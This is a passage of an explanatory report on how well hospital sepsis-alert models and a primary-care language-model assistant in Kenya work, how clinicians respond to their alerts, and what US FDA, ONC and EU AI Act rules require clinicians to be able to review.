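At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. By these counts, about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. An alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, roughly the same as a supporting citation in the study of the CORA assistant. The absence of an alert was even less informative, since it lowered a patient's chance of sepsis only from the average of 6.6% to 5.4%.

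Doctors were also already treating many of the flagged patients promptly. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic's own figures were better, partly because the company defined sepsis by billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model's use of antibiotics as an input also contributed. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% when it used data from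 before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

The rule that advice should make sense has a problem when the software uses the doctor's own decisions as inputs. A doctor who has just ordered antibiotics will find a high sepsis score sensible, but if the order raised the score, the score only reflects the doctor's existing opinion.

The commentary also reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Sepsis is dangerous enough that a one-in-eight chance of it would normally justify checking the patient. But staff who keep getting alerts about patients they are already treating will probably stop reading the alerts and miss the useful ones too.

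### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own patients' records. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, although more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Emory, the employer of the physician who would "trust, but verify". The table shows the results with the threshold at each health system set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

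| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the original at all four sites. But a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases, which supports the Jordanian cardiologist's wish for proof "in our hospital". The new version did worse at the two sites with only specialist referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the original, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several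 conditions and more cancer patients.

The last two rows of the table differ so much because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Evaluation by patient counts the model as right if any score before the onset of sepsis passes the threshold, even one from days earlier. But a nurse looking at an alert needs to know how likely that alert is to be right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation by prediction at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. The area under the curve was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and the share of positive predictions that were right was 14.5% by patient and 4% by prediction. A hospital that asks for good performance data could therefore receive an accurate figure that is little help to staff in judging an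 alert.

Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before the model could give a reliable score. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to show whether the alerts saved lives.

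### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and introduced it at five of its hospitals. When TREWS flags a patient for possible sepsis, the clinician can open a page listing the measurements the model used, with the most important ones starred. The clinician then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives.

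Clinicians used TREWS far more than the Epic model, for which reported use was 13%. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years, and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, usually within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system flagged 82% of patients with sepsis.

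Patients seemed to benefit when clinicians responded quickly to alerts. Among patients with sepsis, the first antibiotic order came about 1.9 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or didn't evaluate it. A larger study in 2022 followed 6,877 patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the study found fewer deaths among those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly.

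Neither comparison was randomised, however. A doctor who has already decided to give antibiotics will readily confirm the alert, so confirmation may follow the decision instead of causing it. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts in the evening and at night, and for patients with severe or complicated illness. Those patients might have done worse however clinicians responded to the alert.

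Clinicians also dismissed correct alerts more often when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. This is the "logical sense" test applied to real patients, and it led clinicians to reject correct advice where it could have helped most. Of 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis and later received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 (29%).

### What earned clinicians' use

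Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. None of them fully understood the model. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert did. The clinicians did not expect understanding the logic behind a particular alert to change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the display of important measurements.

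The clinicians trusted TREWS for other reasons. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had read how the developers validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know about the patients in the validation and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". They all preferred TREWS to the previous alert, which one physician called "irritating" because it kept telling clinicians to reorder the same blood test.

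These answers differ from those of the Emory clinicians, 79% of whom said that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust. Most of the Emory clinicians had never used AI at work, and clinicians may care less about explanations once they have seen a system work. But the Johns Hopkins interviewees had all used TREWS for months and agreed to talk about it, so colleagues who disliked the alerts may not have come forward.

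By the clinicians' own account, understanding the model mattered least to their trust. The interviews don't show how much of that trust came from local results and how much from colleagues' endorsements, because the hospital offered both and colleagues' recommendations were probably based on experience too. The usage records provide some evidence that experience mattered, since clinicians who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly. But this could also be because clinicians who like such tools respond more often.

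The timing of the alerts probably helped clinicians learn from experience. At their request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, which gave them something to verify at the bedside. This made the alerts easier to believe but reduced the advance warning. Clinicians said they could be persuaded to act before symptoms appeared by trial evidence, or by the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

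### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, shows its alerts to nurses when they open the patient's chart. Each alert gives the main reasons for it. The nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately.

COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction if the record seems to contain errors or the patient is too unlike those in the training data (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). Clinicians therefore don't have to work out how much to discount a prediction for an unfamiliar patient, as the physicians choosing a myeloma treatment did, but they do have to notice sepsis in these patients without COMPOSER's help.

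*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers the first five months of COMPOSER alerts at two emergency departments. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify the doctor, and left only 5.9% unanswered. In earlier testing, about one COMPOSER alert in five was right, which is no better than the new Epic model when counted by patient. The low number of alerts and the months of preparation with the nursing staff may therefore explain the high response rate better than accuracy does.

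Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived because of it. But the death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. That prediction is reasonable, since the five months began in December and patients with sepsis do worse in winter, but relying on it makes the result less certain. The fall in deaths was statistically clear at only one of the two hospitals, and the study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

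Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse said they would notify the doctor. That may be because the doctor heard earlier, or because nurses chose this answer for the patients who looked most obviously infected. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of the San Diego system, in which a language model considers other possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's score is uncertain.

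### What a logged response means

Clinicians acknowledged 13% of Epic alerts at one health system, evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and answered 94% of COMPOSER alerts. These figures are hard to compare because the three tools require different actions, and none of those actions means that the clinician agreed. COMPOSER sends no alerts for at least eight hours after any answer, so a busy nurse has a reason to pick one quickly.

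It's also hard to tell whether a clinician who rejected an alert was right. The TREWS records allow a rough estimate, because researchers later identified which patients had sepsis. The figures in the second row are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician evaluated the alert but did not confirm it | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

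Clinicians withheld confirmation from 62% of alerts, and about seven in eight of those decisions look right in hindsight, so the low confirmation rate alone does not show that they distrusted the system. Half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients whom the researchers did not count as having sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.8, which means their judgement added useful information to the alert.

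Hindsight is an imperfect way to judge whether a clinician responded correctly to an alert. Definitions of sepsis based on hospital records usually depend partly on treatment, so a doctor's decision to treat can help a patient meet the definition. A patient might also have been well when the clinician dismissed the alert, then developed sepsis two days later.

None of these counts shows whether the clinician checked. A hospital could look for signs of checking in the rest of the record, such as a repeated blood test or a new examination note between the alert and the response. But if a nurse checked by looking in on the patient and saw them sitting up and eating, that would not be recorded. A doctor who heard about the alert from a nurse and treated the patient without opening the alert would appear to have ignored it.

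### Trials of alerts, and PRECISE

A randomised trial can show whether alerts help patients without anyone having to interpret clinicians' clicks, but trials of sepsis alerts are rare. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured the effects of alerts on real care, and one of these was randomised. In that trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. Boussina and colleagues also mention a trial in which a sepsis alert reduced deaths among intensive care patients, but it included only 142 patients and its result needs repeating.

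The PRECISE trial, the source of the mock alerts shown to the Emory clinicians, tests treatment advice. Earlier research found that one group of sepsis patients, group D, was much more likely to survive on balanced fluids than on normal saline. IVTeam's *Resuscitation with IV crystalloids in sepsis* gives the plan for the trial, which covers six hospitals and compares in-hospital deaths within 30 days.

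Veeva's *precision resuscitation with crystalloids in sepsis* describes the alert that appears when a clinician orders saline for a patient in group D. The clinician is told that preliminary data suggest a survival benefit from balanced fluids and asked whether there is a strong clinical reason to use saline. This describes the evidence honestly, and a physician who insists on robust data could reasonably decline to switch, but the trial can produce robust data only if enough clinicians accept.

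The main analysis counts every patient in the group assigned to alerts, whether or not the clinician changed the fluid, so it measures the alert's effect in practice. If the death rates were similar, the fluid might make no difference, or too few clinicians might have switched. The override log would help distinguish these explanations, because that depends on what clinicians ordered, not why.

### AI Consult in Kenya

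Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda's first language-model assistant gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it, which runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a warning that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen and gives a reason and a suggested action. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow the suggestion.

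In early 2025, Penda assigned AI Consult at random to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

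The fall in errors is encouraging, but the reviewers saw only the notes, and a tool that reviews notes may improve the notes more than the care. Two reviewers who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the Kenyan study and took part in the analysis. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of two Nigerian clinics, avoids part of the problem of judging care from notes, because physicians on site examined the same patients and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

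### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

At first, many clinicians did not act on the red alerts. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still in place, and in the first month the rate was only slightly lower with the tool than without it. (For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts but didn't show them.)

Some of the reasons were practical. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late. Even a timely alert could be awkward if the clinician had just explained the plan to the patient and would have to change it.

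Penda made the software faster, asked clinicians to write notes during the visit and arranged for respected colleagues to coach them. It also told each clinician how their share of visits left in red compared with everyone else's. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

The rate behind this apparent success has the same weakness as other override figures. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate could mean clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or deliberately rejected them. Ranking clinicians by the rate encourages them to accept alerts whether they are right or wrong, and they can also clear an alert by rewording the note.

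The reviewers' ratings show how much the colours were worth. The figures include clinicians who never saw the alerts.

| Colour at the end of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Red alerts were clearly informative, but the reviewers found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, so a clinician who kept their diagnosis despite a red alert was often right. A third of the treatment plans that ended in green contained an error. A clinician who took green to mean that these plans were safe would have made the error of omission that the "logical sense" test cannot catch.

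### A larger trial with little change for patients

A later trial of AI Consult, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, measured whether patients got better. It took place at 16 Penda clinics. The medical education outlet ReachMD reports that it randomised 103 clinical officers, and the medical reference service epocrates reports that it enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those who received usual care. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool.

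The difference in failures could easily be due to chance. If the two groups were about the same size, the true effect could range from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. The range is wider still because each clinician treated many patients. Treatment fails so rarely in primary care that even a useful tool's benefit would be hard to detect within two weeks.

A rare serious case could still matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician named Njeri, who credits the tool with prompting a referral for a child who "would have just gone home". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. One story can't show how often this happens, but a count of treatment failures after 14 days could easily miss the benefit.

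*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) is much more critical of a language-model study at 16 Kenyan clinics, arguing that good average performance hid rare harms and that clinicians did not reliably catch the remaining failures. The *Nature Medicine* trial linked no serious adverse event to AI Consult, which is evidence against frequent serious harm. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians still have to catch the rest, which could be nearly one in ten. Clinicians whose managers rank them on clearing red alerts have less reason to look for alerts that are unsafe or inappropriate.

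### Skills after months of use

Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians, several of whom feared that relying on such tools would weaken clinical skills. One expected many people to follow a tool's instructions and "stop assessing", and reported having already seen this happen.

At Penda, clinicians' first drafts seemed to improve. The share of visits in which the first response to at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned from the alerts to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians who left the most visits in red did not keep improving, and may have stopped paying attention to the tool.

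But the same model that gave the alerts also graded the first drafts, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that scored well. They also knew that the tool would review what they wrote. To find out whether their own judgement had improved or weakened, Penda would have to turn the tool off for some clinicians and have physicians examine the same patients.

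## What US and EU rules say clinicians must be able to check

Versions of the Atlanta physician's two conditions also appear in law. In the United States, a developer can keep some decision support software out of medical device regulation by letting clinicians review the basis of its recommendations. Until 28 December 2026, a separate US rule requires suppliers of certified health-record software to describe the data behind their predictive tools. The European Union's AI Act contains similar duties for most medical AI, but they do not apply yet.

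### The American exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

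1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as trials and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
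4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

Image classifiers fail the first criterion, so a system that reads skin photographs or chest X-rays is a device however good its explanations are. Risk scores are harder to classify because the FDA counts a single potassium result as medical information and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between the two. A language-model assistant that matches a patient's details to guidelines could qualify as a non-device, but probably not if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources.

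### What clinicians should be able to review

The fourth criterion is the closest to the physician's rule. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of its logic or methods, the data it relies on and the results of validation studies
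- relevant details about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

The data description should let clinicians judge whether the data represents their own patients, for example by disease, sex, ethnicity and where the data came from. The validation results should show any groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies a lot. The physicians choosing a myeloma treatment had no validation results for frail patients.

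The FDA's list covers patient data and training data, and the agency also wants developers to identify sources such as guidelines by date or version. It says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A tool based on a guideline can show which entries in the patient's record matched which of the guideline's conditions. A neural network can't show its logic this directly, but the FDA accepts AI methods as a basis for recommendations and does not ask clinicians to follow every calculation. A black-box model could therefore meet the criterion in principle if its developer described the method, data and testing well enough.

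These are recommendations, and a developer may make review possible in another way. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let users do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis, but nobody has to show that clinicians on a ward review it in practice.

A clinician can also review the basis of a recommendation without verifying the recommendation itself. For example, a description of how a developer validated a risk score will not show that a patient's oxygen probe is loose, though a warning about an implausible reading might.

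### When there is no time to review

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, and is therefore a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendations. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

This affects intensive and emergency care most. Hospitals can still use these tools, but the developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include authorisation before sale, so some of the checking moves from the clinician to the regulator. The FDA's 2022 guidance had already listed software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician as examples of devices.

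The FDA may be right that clinicians have no time to review an algorithm's basis, even when they have time to verify its advice. An emergency physician can often re-examine a patient in a minute or two, but reading a validation study takes much longer. The FDA's reasoning may therefore be compatible with the emergency physician's rule of "trust, but verify", although the two seem to conflict.

The guidance includes pairs of examples that differ mainly in urgency.

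| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

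These examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and much of hospital medicine falls within it. A tool might predict which ward patients will deteriorate over the next three days, or which will return to hospital within a month. Urgency can also vary between patients when the software is the same. A doctor may have an hour to think about a moderately raised sepsis score in a stable patient, but almost no time if the patient's blood pressure is falling.

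The time limit also raises a legal question, because the four criteria in the statute do not mention time. Covington, an American law firm, reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that critics of the 2022 guidance, one of whom now chairs the Senate's health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute. The same objection could be made to the time limit, but the FDA has a reasonable answer, since clinicians can't use their right to review the basis for a recommendation if they have no time to do so. The lack of a clear boundary is a bigger problem for developers, who must decide whether a tool is exempt before they sell it.

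### One recommendation instead of several

The FDA interprets the third criterion as requiring exempt software to offer options rather than a specific answer or directive. A ranked list of treatments can qualify, but a single treatment normally does not. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position, saying it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

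This change removes an incentive to pad a list with treatments that no doctor should choose. But the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can change its enforcement policy. It issued two versions of this guidance in January 2026 alone. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the first as an incremental revision.

It may also be hard to establish that only one option is appropriate, and the developer will usually make that judgement first. Bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, for example, so the only sensible drug at one hospital could be the wrong one at another. Choosing a fluid for sepsis raises a similar difficulty. An alert like the one in the PRECISE trial proposes a single fluid, although doctors don't yet know whether it is better. In contrast, one of the FDA's examples of exempt software reads daily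 blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids.

### The label on predictive tools

The second American rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which, like the FDA, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). ONC runs a certification programme for health-record software, and certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

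Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required developers of certified software to provide "source attributes" for the decision support they supply. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) gives the number of fields as 31 for predictive tools and 13 for tools based directly on evidence such as guidelines. ONC also calls the set of attributes a "model card", which is a standard summary of what an AI model is for, how its developer built it and how well it works.

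The 31 fields include who built and paid for the tool, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) states that users must be able to reach a plain-language description directly on the screen, by drilling down, or through a link. HTI-1 also required developers of predictive tools to manage the tools' risks.

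HTI-1 covers some tools that the FDA's exemption does not. For example, a sepsis score needs a label even if it is too urgent to qualify for the exemption. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* makes clear that the labeling requirement also applies to another company's model if the developer of the record software supplies it as part of a certified product. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers.

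A year later, ONC proposed to abolish the labels. The proposal, HTI-5, appeared on 29 December 2025 and drew more than 6,400 comments. It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule of 28 October 2026 removed only 14. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the final rule still ends both the source-attribute requirements behind the labels and the risk-management duties, effective 28 December 2026. In early December, the labels are therefore still compulsory.

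### Does anybody read the labels?

ONC's main reason, given in the Federal Register (2025), was that it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the labels had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. ONC had once estimated that the labels could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models. It now concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

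A lack of public evidence is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because nobody had to publish how often people opened the labels. ONC had better data on other functions but gave no comparable count for source attributes. For example, as evidence that clinicians used a tool for reconciling outside records, it cited developers' test reports, in which Epic counted 66 million reconciled medications in 2024. Hospitals had also had the labels for only about a year, and they do not choose a new sepsis model every year.

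Software developers who wanted ONC to drop the label requirement claimed that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the labels. They also complained, more fairly, that they had to follow rules that many other companies selling medical AI did not. ONC said it lacked the authority to treat them all alike.

Still, ONC is probably right about busy clinicians. The Johns Hopkins staff who used the TREWS sepsis alerts had little time to explore the basis for them. Even when Hussain and colleagues made physicians read about a further check on a model, most could not correctly describe it afterwards. A label that takes several clicks to reach will do little to help a doctor decide about the next patient.

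If so, the FDA's exemption has a problem too. Under the fourth criterion, software can avoid device regulation because clinicians are able to review the basis for its advice and so need not rely primarily on it. Yet in the same year that the FDA recommended detailed disclosures for this purpose, ONC dropped similar ones, partly because clinicians did not seem to use them. The two positions are legally compatible, since a developer can make review possible even if no clinician does it, but patients benefit only when the review takes place.

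Clinicians are more likely to see some of the FDA's recommended disclosures than a label. For example, the software can show beside its recommendation that a blood result is missing, and the clinician can then order the test. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the user. A description of the training data is harder to act on unless the software compares the patient with that data. The San Diego sepsis model does this and gives no score if the patient is too unlike its training cases.

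### Hospitals and auditors as readers

Supporters reply that the labels mainly serve the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety, rather than clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, makes this argument. A committee could ask for the label before switching a tool on, and later compare the developer's promises with the results. According to the essay, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels, and some gave the same reason.

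Having a committee read the label also takes less staff time. If 500 clinicians each spent ten minutes on a label, that would take 83 hours. Five committee members spending two hours each would take ten, and they could refuse to install the tool or demand a local test first. The senior oncology nurse in Jordan relied on this kind of arrangement.

Some institutions did plan to use the labels this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an AI governance handbook, makes source attributes a required item on a hospital's checklist for new clinical AI tools. The American Hospital Association sent ONC a letter asking it to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The checklist and letter show that hospitals wanted the information, but not that it led them to choose better tools.

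Even after the repeal, federal rules forbid hospitals to discriminate through patient care decision support tools. ONC had said the labels' source attributes would help hospitals comply, and hospitals will now have to get that information through their contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that this shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. A large hospital group can probably insist on all 31 fields, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever its supplier offers. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new labels.

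Auditors need records of performance as well as labels. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This use of AI differs from advising a doctor. The figures came from records of decisions, and a description of the training data could not have supplied them. The TREWS records allow a similar check on sepsis alerts.

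### The EU AI Act

In the United States, letting clinicians review the basis of a recommendation can help software avoid regulation, whereas the European Union requires transparency from software that is already regulated. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess it before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally meets both conditions, so a European developer cannot avoid the Act's duties by explaining the software's recommendations well.

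Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the person or organisation using the system, which will often be a hospital. The developer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people, the input data it needs, and the data used to train and test it. These instructions resemble the American label, but hospitals are among their intended readers from the start.

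Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Those people must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act makes no exception for urgent decisions, although oversight measures must suit the risks and the setting. An emergency department therefore could not assume that a regulator's approval replaces its own supervision.

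As of December 2026, none of these duties bind developers of AI medical devices or the hospitals using them. The Act as passed would have applied the duties to such devices from 2 August 2027, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone that date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed to stop applying the Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices and to cover AI through the device rules instead. Hospitals buying AI now cannot be sure that Articles 13 and 14 will ever apply to it in their present form.

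Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. Awareness may not help much, since even a 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect physicians from errors planted in a language model's output. The right to override wrong advice also doesn't help a clinician who finds that advice convincing.
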